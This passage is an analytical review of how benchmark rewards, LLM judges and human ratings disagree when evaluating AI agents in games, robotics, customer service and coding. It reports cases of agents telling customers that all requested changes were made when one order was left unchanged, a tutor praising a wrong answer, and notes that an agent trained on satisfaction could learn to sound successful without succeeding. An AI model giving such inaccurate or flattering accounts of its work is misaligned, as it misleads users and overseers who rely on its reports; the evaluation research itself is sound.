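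Both mistakes were rare in games between agents, at no more than 1.2% of turns for any agent but the random one, so people do seem to notice them. This comparison would be firmer if we knew how often agents made them in the games with people. But 87% of complaints about discards concerned other discards, so an agent that never discarded a known playable card could still make many moves that its partner found questionable.

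### Whether a general reward for human partners could exist

None of the measures predicted ratings strongly, even in a game as restricted as Hanabi. Siu and colleagues infer that researchers are unlikely to find a "general purpose" reward for training agents to work with people in less restricted settings. Their data support the narrower conclusion that no single one of these measures predicts well how an individual will rate a Hanabi partner.

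One reason is that people disagreed widely, and the ratings of high-scoring agents covered nearly the whole scale. Most of the measures give each agent a single number, which cannot explain why two people rate the same agent differently. If differences between agents accounted for a quarter of the variation in ratings, a measure that matched the agents' average ratings perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.25, or 0.5, with individual ratings. A reward could still be useful if it made people like an agent more on average, even if it didn't predict each person's taste.

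There were also only seven agents, excluding the random agent, and three of those were versions of Off-Belief. With seven agents, a correlation of 0.6 between a measure and the agents' average ratings would have a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.93.

Siu and colleagues tested the measures one at a time because many were too strongly correlated for the analysis to separate their effects. They recommend training agents on a blend of the measures but did not test how well any blend predicts ratings.

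They expect prediction to be harder outside Hanabi because people would have more to react to. But some of those behaviours might predict ratings well. For example, a clear explanation may matter a great deal to an airline passenger, and a game without speech cannot test this. However, Siu and colleagues point out that people may like varied actions in Hanabi but want a repetitive, predictable partner on a production line. This is a good reason to doubt that one formula would suit every task, but one game is not enough to find out. A better test would use the same measures in several games, each with dozens of different agents.

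### Scripted tests and human judges

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had compared a larger group of agents in a more open setting. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) uses the Playhouse, a simulated house where a person gives an agent instructions, such as lifting an object, or asks it questions. People judged each agent during live sessions, over an average of about 2,200 five-minute episodes. The DeepMind team then checked how well three cheaper methods reproduced the resulting ranking:

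| Method | Rank correlation with live judgements |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Success on scripted tasks, judged by a program | 0.64 |
| Success on replayed situations, judged by people | 0.81 |

The first method gives every action equal weight, and an agent spends most of its time doing nothing in particular, so a single decisive grasp barely affects the result. The scripted tasks resemble today's agent benchmarks, but someone has to define success in code. For "lift the object", the programmer must decide how high is high enough, and a question such as "what are you looking at right now" has too many good answers to list. The scripted score also became less informative once agents reached a certain level of competence.

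For the third method, the team replayed the beginning of a recorded interaction between two people, then let the agent take over. Other people watched a video of the result and marked it as a success or failure. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live sessions required. Because people still judged the results, the correlation of 0.81 shows that two kinds of human judgement agree, but it doesn't show that a program can replace human judges.

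The reported *p*-values imply that the comparison covered about 20 agents. With that number, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.26 to 0.85 for scripted tasks and 0.56 to 0.92 for replayed situations, which leaves some doubt about how much better the replays are. The live judgements were also flawed because people gave easier instructions to less competent agents, which would have made weak agents look better than they were.

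A score can also rank agents correctly when all of them are bad. In *IDAT* (2024), a study of agents that carry out people's instructions, human judges generally preferred the agent with the higher automatic score. But their comments showed that no agent had met their expectations or completed the tasks, and the score did not reliably indicate what had gone wrong.

### Scores and ratings in a shared kitchen

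A more recent experiment, reported in Sheng and Paleja's *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), found broader agreement. It used Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen and earn points mainly by cooking and serving onion soup. Sheng and Paleja designed an agent called IBTS to steer a team towards patterns of cooperation that had earned high scores in training, and compared it with two other learned agents, MEP and GAMMA. Ten people each played alone with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third member. Each person or pair played in three kitchens with all three agents.

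IBTS scored significantly higher than both rivals in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one, a single person and the agent had to pass ingredients along a chain, and IBTS averaged 251.4 points, MEP 217.0 and GAMMA 173.7. In the other, which used a different kitchen and teams with two people, IBTS averaged 479.1, MEP 435.1 and GAMMA 423.0.

After three games with each agent, players rated fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work on five-point scales. Sheng and Paleja report that players generally rated IBTS more favourably than the other two agents on several of these qualities. They report neither a correlation between scores and ratings nor a statistical test of the ratings. With only three agents, the highest-scoring one would be rated first one time in three even if ratings were unrelated to scores. Players who had both a human and a machine partner trusted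 the human more, so IBTS's higher scores did not make it as trusted as a person.

### Quality among successful robot runs

Robot benchmarks commonly use pass/fail scores too. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) asked whether people see consistent differences among successful attempts, and whether a program can measure them. They recorded 105 attempts by three learned control programs at seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole. Fifteen people rated every attempt from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect), without knowing which program had produced it.

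The raters agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. On the 81 successful attempts alone, alpha fell to 0.52, because degrees of success are harder to judge than whether an attempt succeeded. The average of all 15 ratings was still reliable, at 0.95, so the differences among successes were not just noise.

The program, called SPECTRA, learns what good execution looks like from 30 successful demonstrations of each task. It finds the relationships between objects that hardly vary at each stage, such as the alignment of the peg with the hole during insertion. It then penalizes a new attempt for straying further than the demonstrations did:

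*Q* = e^(−*c*/2) × *γ*

Here *c* is the average penalty, and *γ* is 1 if the objects end in the right positions and 0 otherwise. A successful attempt with no penalty gets a *Q* of 1, and one with an average penalty of 1 gets 0.61.

Across all 105 attempts, *Q* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average human rating, partly because success is easy to distinguish from failure. Among the successful attempts, where a pass/fail score cannot correlate with anything, the correlation was 0.61. On the same attempts, the correlation was only 0.05 for a vision-language model that graded the videos and 0.42 for the length of the robot's path, counting shorter paths as better.

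The measure that best matched people's ratings depended on the task. *Q* correlated with ratings at 0.89 when the robot placed a sphere, but at only 0.22 when it closed a drawer. Smoothness of movement did better on the drawer, at 0.54, but smoother attempts at inserting a peg tended to get lower ratings. The raters also worked from written quality criteria for each task, which may have led them to look for the kind of precision that *Q* measures.

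*Q* measures how closely an attempt follows the demonstrations, so a robot that found a different but equally good method would get a lower score. Its scoring can also be stricter than a person's. Genua and colleagues scored 360 demonstrations by people controlling a real robot. All of them had looked successful on inspection, but 13 received a 0 because an object was slightly out of place.

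## Customer-service agents: task reward against users' judgements

An airline passenger usually can't see the database that holds her booking, whereas Hanabi players can see their score and people watching a robot can see whether the peg went into the hole. The passenger has to trust the agent's message that her booking has changed, so her judgement may differ from the reward on whether the agent did its job, as well as on how pleasant it was.

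τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer talks to the agent and a program checks the final database, make it possible to study such disagreements. Two teams have added human judgement to this arrangement. Both found that it agreed poorly with the reward, but they drew almost opposite conclusions.

### People in the customer's role

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each participant read an instruction, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and shop tasks, for a total of 495 conversations.

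Afterwards, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They could answer "yes", "fully", "partially", "no" because the task had failed, or "no" because of a policy issue that the agent had clearly explained. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The second figure implies that users judged 67% of the rewarded conversations successful, so they reported success about equally often whatever the reward. The reward is therefore a poor guide to users' judgements, but the figures don't show which was right, so the first figure doesn't establish that the reward is usually wrong when it records a failure.

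The figures also depend on how Zhou and colleagues grouped the five answers. Their chart has only three categories, "yes", "no" and "policy-constrained", and they don't explain which one includes "partially". Their description of the 33% implies that "partially" counted as a failure among the rewarded conversations. If it counted as a success among the others, the 70.6% is too high.

Refusals are a bigger problem, because the agent has done its job but the customer's task remains undone. The published percentages are consistent with about 74 such refusals, about 60 of which received a reward of 1. Depending on where Zhou and colleagues counted them, the share of conversations that users thought the agent had handled properly would be roughly as follows:

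| Refusals in the published percentages | Handled properly, reward 1 | Handled properly, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as unsuccessful | 86% | 78% |
| Counted as successful | 67% | 71% |

The correlation between the reward and users' judgements is weak in both cases, at about 0.10 in the first and slightly negative in the second. But a developer who reads the 33% as a rate of false successes could be badly misled, because in the first case users thought the agent had failed or fallen short in only about 14% of the rewarded conversations.

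Participants also rated the exchange itself, including its efficiency, how human the agent seemed and the agent's overall performance. Zhou and colleagues chart these ratings by reward but do not report correlations. They describe the two reward groups as "nearly indistinguishable" on overall score, efficiency and human-likeness, and conclude that the reward is unrelated to the quality people perceive.

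This is good evidence that the reward does not identify the conversations people disliked. It doesn't show whether the reward can rank agents, because everyone talked to the same one. The agent's style may also have varied too little between conversations for the ratings to differ much. A study with ten agents, some curt and some patient, could find a stronger or weaker relationship.

### Simulated customers

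Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, and most were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number and finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

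To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues compare how often people and a simulator do the same thing:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*m*, *h*) ÷ (*m* + *h*)

Here *m* is the simulator's rate and *h* is the rate among people. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had fewer than three words, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of 6.7 out of 100. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, giving a similarity of 47.6.

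Zhou and colleagues combine many such comparisons into an index with two further measures: whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates conversations as people do. The index averages 92.7 when they compare one group of participants with another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. A prompt based on the study's findings instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person. Some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

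The agent earned a reward of 1 in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulators that volunteer information and stay patient when the agent makes mistakes. Some of the gap may instead arise because people forget to make requests. The agent is scored on everything in the customer's instruction, so if a person forgets the second of two requests, the agent scores 0 even if it does everything she asked.

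Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. That could easily exceed the difference between two agents a company is comparing, so the company should test both with the same simulator.

Language models' ratings are also an unreliable substitute for people's. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, its scores were 1.11 points higher for how human the agent seemed, on a three-option scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-point scale. Its scores for task completion were slightly lower. A developer who surveyed simulated customers would have overestimated how much people liked the agent.

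### Observers who rated the feeling of service

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examines how companies choose which version of an agent to release. Simulated customers talk to each version, an LLM judge scores the conversations, and the company releases the version with the higher score. Developers usually check such a judge against human satisfaction. The three researchers, who work at Amazon, used simulated customers and human observers to test whether satisfaction shows that the agent succeeded.

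Three people each rated the same 150 τ²-bench conversations from 1 to 7. They read only the visible messages and didn't know the reward or which version of the agent was in each conversation. Their instructions were to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The raters agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79.

The correlation between the panel's satisfaction ratings and the reward was −0.147. With 150 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.01, so these data are compatible with at most a very weak positive relationship. The panel gave 40 conversations an average of at least 5, and 23 of these (57.5%) had failed according to the reward. The failure rate was 57.3% both among the 110 conversations rated lower and across all 150, so a high satisfaction rating did not help predict whether a conversation had failed.

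Observers also rated the agent's respect, clarity and helpfulness, and whether they would return. The correlations between these ratings and success were all between -0.17 and 0.17. People who liked a conversation in one respect mostly liked it in the others, so the five ratings are not independent results. One general impression may explain all of them, as with the questionnaires that show a halo effect.

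An observer can be pleased with a conversation in which the agent fails its task. In one example, a customer asks how many T-shirt options the shop has and asks the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent checks his identity, lists the options and reports that it has made both changes. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one pending order unchanged, and nothing in the chat showed this.

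The averages for different versions of the agent are more encouraging. Bodhwani and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations and deliberately impaired four of them, for example by cutting its messages short. The panel's satisfaction averaged 4.17 for the eight working versions and 3.35 for the four impaired ones. Across all 12, satisfaction correlates with the success rate at about 0.51, but with so few versions the interval is wide, from −0.09 to 0.84.

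One exception was a crippled version that had to stop after six steps. It never completed a task, but its average of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12. Each message was helpful as far as it went, so an observer judging the manner of service had little to criticise.

If people preferred the working versions but individual ratings correlated slightly negatively with success, then among conversations from the same version, people probably tended to prefer the failed ones. Bodhwani and colleagues don't test why. This may be because simulated customers often ask for something the policy forbids. An agent that gives in receives a reward of 0, but the conversation may be more pleasant to read than one that ends in a refusal.

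### A judge that reads the records

*GAUGE* also reports a correlation of 0.94, but this isn't evidence about satisfaction because it comes from a different rater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, answering a different question. Claude read complete transcripts, including the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal. It was instructed to prioritize policy compliance first and task resolution second, ahead of efficiency and professionalism.

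Bodhwani and colleagues used this judge on about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, built from 13 language models, mostly at two settings of randomness. They ranked the agents by average judge score and by average reward, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. That correlation is strong, but the judge checks policy and completion, which is much the same as what the reward measures, so the result doesn't show that customers' approval would rank the agents in the same order.

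The judge was much less accurate on single conversations. About 20% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Of the 150 conversations that the panel rated, the judge approved 63, and 30 of those had failed. It gave 7 out of 7 to the conversation about the T-shirts, even though it could see the tool calls and one was missing.

Bodhwani and colleagues also had the same model imitate an ordinary shopper who sees only the chat and rates how it felt. In this role, the model was no better than chance at telling successes from failures: a successful conversation had a 49% chance of getting a higher rating than a failed one, compared with 73% when the model acted as the policy judge. The policy judge had more evidence and also answered a different question, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

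Yet the imitation shopper's average ratings rank the 25 agents in a fairly similar order to the reward, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 calculated from the values that Bodhwani and colleagues publish for each agent. This is probably because stronger language models do better on both measures. The data support their statement that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success" for individual conversations, but not for comparisons across a wide range of agents, at least when a language model supplies the ratings.

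Even the policy judge was less reliable when agents were close in quality, which is the choice a company usually faces. In the 87 pairs where success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the agent with the lower reward 27 times, or 31% (95% interval 12% to 50%). When the rewards were further apart, it did so in about 1% of pairs.

Some of those 27 disagreements may be due to chance rather than the judge's mistakes. Most agents' success rates have a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the difference between two of them typically has a standard error of about 5 points. In a close pair, the agent with the lower measured reward may be the better one. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreements, because the judge ranked three OpenAI agents first, second and third, while their rewards placed them third, seventh and ninth.

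Averaging four LLM judges didn't help, because they tended to make the same errors. The error fell to 14.8% when the judge declined to choose between agents whose scores differed by no more than the noise, but it then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs. For the rest, a company would need more tasks or some other reason to prefer one agent.

Changing the simulated customer affected the agents' scores more than their order. On shop tasks with the 12 versions of Sonnet, replacing the simulator with GPT-5.4 reduced the average reward from 0.32 to 0.21. Across the 25 agents, the same replacement only reduced the correlation between the judge's ranking and the reward's from 0.94 to 0.93. Instructing the customer to be impatient, distracted, anxious or otherwise difficult can also make an agent score much lower. With six personalities, including a cooperative one, the average reward was 0.27,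 compared with 0.47 for the benchmark's usual customer.

### Two explanations for the same disagreement

Zhou and colleagues blame the reward, which they believe misses successes that people recognise. Bodhwani and colleagues treat the reward as the truth and conclude that satisfied people are often wrong about success. The two studies differ in several ways that could each produce a disagreement:

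| | Zhou and colleagues | Bodhwani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A person playing a role | A language model |
| Rater | The same person | Three people who read the chat |
| Evidence | The instruction, the chat and traces of the agent's tool use | The visible chat |
| Main question | Did the agent complete the task? | How satisfying did the service feel? |
| Benchmark | τ-bench | τ²-bench |

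The participants in the first study knew what they had asked for, which gives their answers some authority. But they had nothing at stake and never learned what the database contained, whereas a real passenger would find out at the airport that her booking was wrong. Traces of the agent's work were on the screen, though some participants seem to have noticed them mainly because they made the replies look long. A lay person could easily have missed a wrong payment method in these traces.

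Participants could also cause a reward of 0 by departing from the instruction. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played their part badly. Of 51 conversations that one of the researchers had checked, GPT-5 accepted 36, and the researcher had also judged 34 of those acceptable. But the screening required only a reasonable effort, so a conscientious participant could pass and still choose a different flight from the one in the answer key. The agent could then get a reward of 0 even though it had done nothing wrong and the user was right to call the task complete.

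The observers in the second study had no request of their own to compare with the result. They were also told to ignore the mechanics and that an agent could feel great to talk to without solving the problem. If they followed those instructions, a low correlation between their ratings and success is unsurprising. The study therefore shows that developers can't infer success from a pleasant chat, but it doesn't test how well people judge success when asked to. Bodhwani and colleagues make no claim about how often people would agree with the reward.

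Their conclusion still matters to a company that treats user satisfaction as a sign of success, and matters more to one that trains its agent on it, because an agent can earn approval by sounding as if it has completed a task even when it hasn't.

Errors in the tasks weaken both explanations. The maintainers of the benchmark that Yao and colleagues introduced now mark its original version as outdated, and in March 2026 they released corrected tasks as part of τ³-bench. Zhou and colleagues used the original version, but they point out that every simulator faced the same tasks as the human participants, so the errors affect the results for both. That argument supports their findings about simulators much better than their claim about the reward, because a wrong answer key can give a reward of 0 to a conversation that a user rightly calls successful.

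τ²-bench is not free of the problem. Bodhwani and colleagues stress that its airline reward involves no language model, and that 62.1% of the airline conversations that satisfied the imitation shopper had failed, compared with 24.1% in the shop. But a program applies a wrong answer key just as consistently as a right one. The later correction of many airline tasks is a reason to trust the lower shop figure more.

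Their best evidence that users can be happy with a failed conversation comes from outside customer service. Human graders checked the answers in a set of mathematics tutoring sessions, so faulty database keys could not affect the results. Users rated 31 of 50 conversations at least 8 out of 10, but 12 of those 31 ended with a wrong answer. In one problem, 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, then congratulated the student on a total of 165, when the correct total is 330. The student rated the session 10 out of 10.

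The reward was not too strict in that case. But without the failure rate among the other 19 sessions, we can't tell from the figure of 12 out of 31 whether satisfaction was uninformative or only imperfect.

### Expert review of disputed runs

Someone has to examine the disputed conversations to find out whether the user or the reward was right. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) did this in *AGENTREWARDBENCH* for agents that use websites, for example to find a second-hand phone and post an offer on it. They collected 1,302 runs by four language models on five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning, and could look at the websites themselves when screenshots were not enough. The experts discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

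The experts' judgements then served as a check on the benchmarks' own rules. When the rules counted a run as successful, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For every 100 such runs, the rules would have counted about 67 successes, 11 of which were actually failures. The rules were fairly trustworthy when they reported success but much less so when they reported failure, often because the agent had found a valid result that the programmer had not foreseen.

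LLM judges erred in the opposite direction, by approving too many failed runs. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text description of the final web page, recognised 83.1% of the runs that experts judged successful, but only 69.8% of the runs it approved were successful. It would have recorded about 119 successes for every 100 the experts found. An agent developer could use the rules to confirm success and have experts review only the runs the rules reject.

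A second person reviewed one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks and agreed with the experts' verdicts on success 89.3% of the time. All six experts did research on web agents, so they may have shared assumptions about what counts as finishing a task. The rules' accuracy also varied between sets of tasks. The experts confirmed the success of every run that the rules marked as successful on one set of office tasks, but only a quarter of such runs on a small set of open-ended searches.

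These results make it plausible that τ-bench also misses successes, but they don't indicate how many, because its database check works differently from the rules for websites. The method used by Lù and colleagues does carry over to τ-bench. They asked separately whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it did anything that could cause unwanted side effects and whether it repeated itself without making progress. Separate answers distinguish a wasteful success from a failure, which a single rating does not.

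Specialists could do the same with the roughly 127 conversations in Zhou and colleagues' study that users considered successful but that received a reward of 0. Each would have one of three explanations. If the answer key was wrong, the reward was wrong, as Zhou and colleagues argue. If the agent left an order unchanged and the user didn't notice, the user was mistaken, the kind of error Bodhwani and colleagues warn about. If the participant asked for something other than what the instruction said, neither the agent nor the reward program made a mistake, and the conversation shouldn't count as evidence for either position.

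Researchers could measure how much the missing evidence affects satisfaction by asking customers to rate a conversation, showing them what had changed in their account, and then asking the same questions again. The passenger who had praised a pleasant agent might lower her rating when she saw that her flight was still on Tuesday. If her rating barely changed, she would be judging something other than whether the agent completed the task, and seeing her account would not bring her rating into line with the reward.

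## Coding agents: passing tests against expert review

Maintainers, the people who run a software project, can read every line an agent has changed, whereas an airline passenger can't look into the airline's database. A contributor sends the maintainers a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description, and they either merge it (add it to the project) or ask for revisions. They have to keep the code working for years, so they may not want a change even if it works today.

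### What tests check and what maintainers ask

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* uses the same pass/fail rule as SWE-bench Verified. One group of tests checks the repair, and another checks that what already worked still works.

Maintainers ask for more. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, worked with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects and arrived at six questions:

- Does the change solve the problem?
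- Does it break anything that worked before?
- Does it pass the project's build, formatting and style checks?
- Do the contributor's own tests detect the original problem?
- Does it touch only what it needs to?
- Is the code readable and in keeping with the project's conventions?

The two groups of tests address only the first two questions, and only for the cases that their writers thought of.

One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. However, if a maintainer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. A test of the current output cannot detect this flaw, but the task's rubric requires every line to go through the function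 before the code can be merged.

### Working code that was not ready to merge

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with holistic review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The tasks came from METR's trial of developer productivity, and each had taken a person between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the human contributors' tests.

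The agent passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. METR staff then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of the 18. Four of those 15 had passed the tests, and none of the 15 was fit to merge as submitted. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect core function | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
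| Inadequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Runs that passed the tests were more likely to have a working core function. The other failures were about as common in runs that passed as in runs that failed, so a pass gave little information about them. Every run had at least three of the five failures. The agent's instructions included running the project's formatting checks, so an incomplete request does not explain the formatting errors.

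One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting symbols such as family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined characters. The agent's function worked like the human-written one and passed its 26 tests. But it was longer, didn't use an existing helper function and contained unnecessary checks, and the pull request lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

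For the four runs that passed, the estimated time to make the work mergeable averaged 26 minutes, a third of the 1.3 hours people took on average to do the tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough. They suggest that much of the work was already done, which a verdict of "not mergeable" doesn't show, though a test score of 1 still overstates how finished it was.

Four runs are also too few to establish how often passing code is fit to merge, because zero out of four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The reviewers compared the agent's work with the human version but were not maintainers of either project, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

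### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR told the maintainers that some of the changes they would see came from people, but not which ones.

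The maintainers could accept a change or request revisions. They could not run the projects' automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed an automated grader based on tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. In the August study, every run that passed had inadequate tests, so this instruction probably made the maintainers' standard much easier to meet.

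Reviewers sometimes reject good work. To find out how often, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they considered these changes 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore divides by this figure:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate for AI changes ÷ 0.68

A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

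On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted rates. These two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

| | Share of all attempts | Share of attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 40% |
| Accepted, adjusted | 34% | 59% |

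The maintainers rejected about 60% of the changes that had passed the tests. After the adjustment, a little over 40% were unfit to merge, which METR describes as roughly half.

### How far to trust the adjustment

The 68% figure comes from only 47 changes, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted acceptance rate for test-passing changes would be 74% if the true figure were 54%, and 50% if it were 80%, so between a quarter and a half of these changes would be unfit.

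Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have refused. If they accepted 10% of unfit changes, the share of fit changes would be (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 52%, instead of 59%. Maintainers do make such mistakes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had made to speed up software, and nine gave no significant speedup or slowed the software on the main workload. Measurement is a better test of a claim about speed than an expert's decision to merge.

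Knowing who wrote a change can also affect a reviewer's verdict. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For changes that reorganize code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. METR hid the author for this reason, but concedes that maintainers could have recognized an agent's style or remembered a human change that their project had merged. Either would make the agents look worse than they were.

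### Missed bugs and poor style

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they rejected each change. Some changes did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke something else. The tests are supposed to detect both faults, so these are cases of mismeasured success. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. These are cases of unmeasured quality, which no test of the program's behaviour would reveal.

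The mix of failures differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 mostly replaced test failures with failures on code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Better tests would have helped most with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes and much less with GPT-5's.

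Each rejected change has only one recorded reason, so a change that is both faulty and poorly written may be counted only as faulty. The breakdown therefore probably understates how common poor code quality was.

A program can check some aspects of code quality. UC Riverside's *Repository-Level Maintainability Benchmark* adds checks of a program's structure to the usual tests of its behaviour. Of 483 results, 64 (13%) behaved correctly but had a structure that would make the code harder to extend or test. Someone has to decide in advance what a good structure looks like for such checks, which is easier in the benchmark's 21 small prepared cases than in a large project.

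### Ranking models by tests and by maintainers

Tests could overstate every model's ability and still put the models in the right order. METR's additional analysis allows a rough check. It estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
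| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Both methods rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last, though by the maintainers' verdicts it ties with GPT-5. They rank the other three models in exactly opposite orders. Those three differ little on either measure, and METR warns that the estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length. As with the airline's shortlist, the score is better at distinguishing an old model from a new one than at distinguishing close competitors.

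### METR's own limits

The agents had one attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards, and it expects that better prompts would solve many of the problems.

METR also assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. The sample was small and not random, but correcting for this error rate hardly altered the results. The tests therefore seem to err mostly by passing changes that maintainers would reject, whereas the rules for website agents that Lù and colleagues examined missed many successes. One likely reason for the difference is that people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid repairs.

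The gap ranged from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these data can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a strict project.

METR is least sure about the rate of improvement. Adjusted acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year with a standard error of 5.5. For models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it reverses. So the study doesn't show whether the gap is widening.

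The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports co-author Joel Becker's view that even a tenfold gap closes fast if AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, closing it would take 10 to 20 months. But his argument holds only if the work improves as quickly by maintainers' standards as by the tests, and METR could not determine whether it does.

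### Newer models

No direct replication with models from the second half of 2026 seems to exist. The closest evidence is Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). Maintainers write the criteria for each task in advance, but programs and LLM judges, rather than maintainers, apply them to each change. Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change gets a weighted share of the remaining points.

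Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks in the first version, in June. These are the scores of six later models on the two versions that followed:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

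A change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of mergeable changes is at least as high as the score. For Opus 5.5 on version 2.0, that share is at least 45.5%. METR measured how many changes worked but had a fault that only a maintainer would object to. The scores here don't show how many of the remaining changes are of that kind.

SWE-2 fell from third place to last when Cognition raised the standard. Stricter review may not be the reason, because FrontierCode 2.0 also has larger tasks, with 89% more changed lines in the average reference solution. Cognition sells its own coding agent, and outsiders cannot easily check the grading because the company keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* is an outside description of the earlier version, but it takes its results from Cognition's data.

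### Several aspects of the same session

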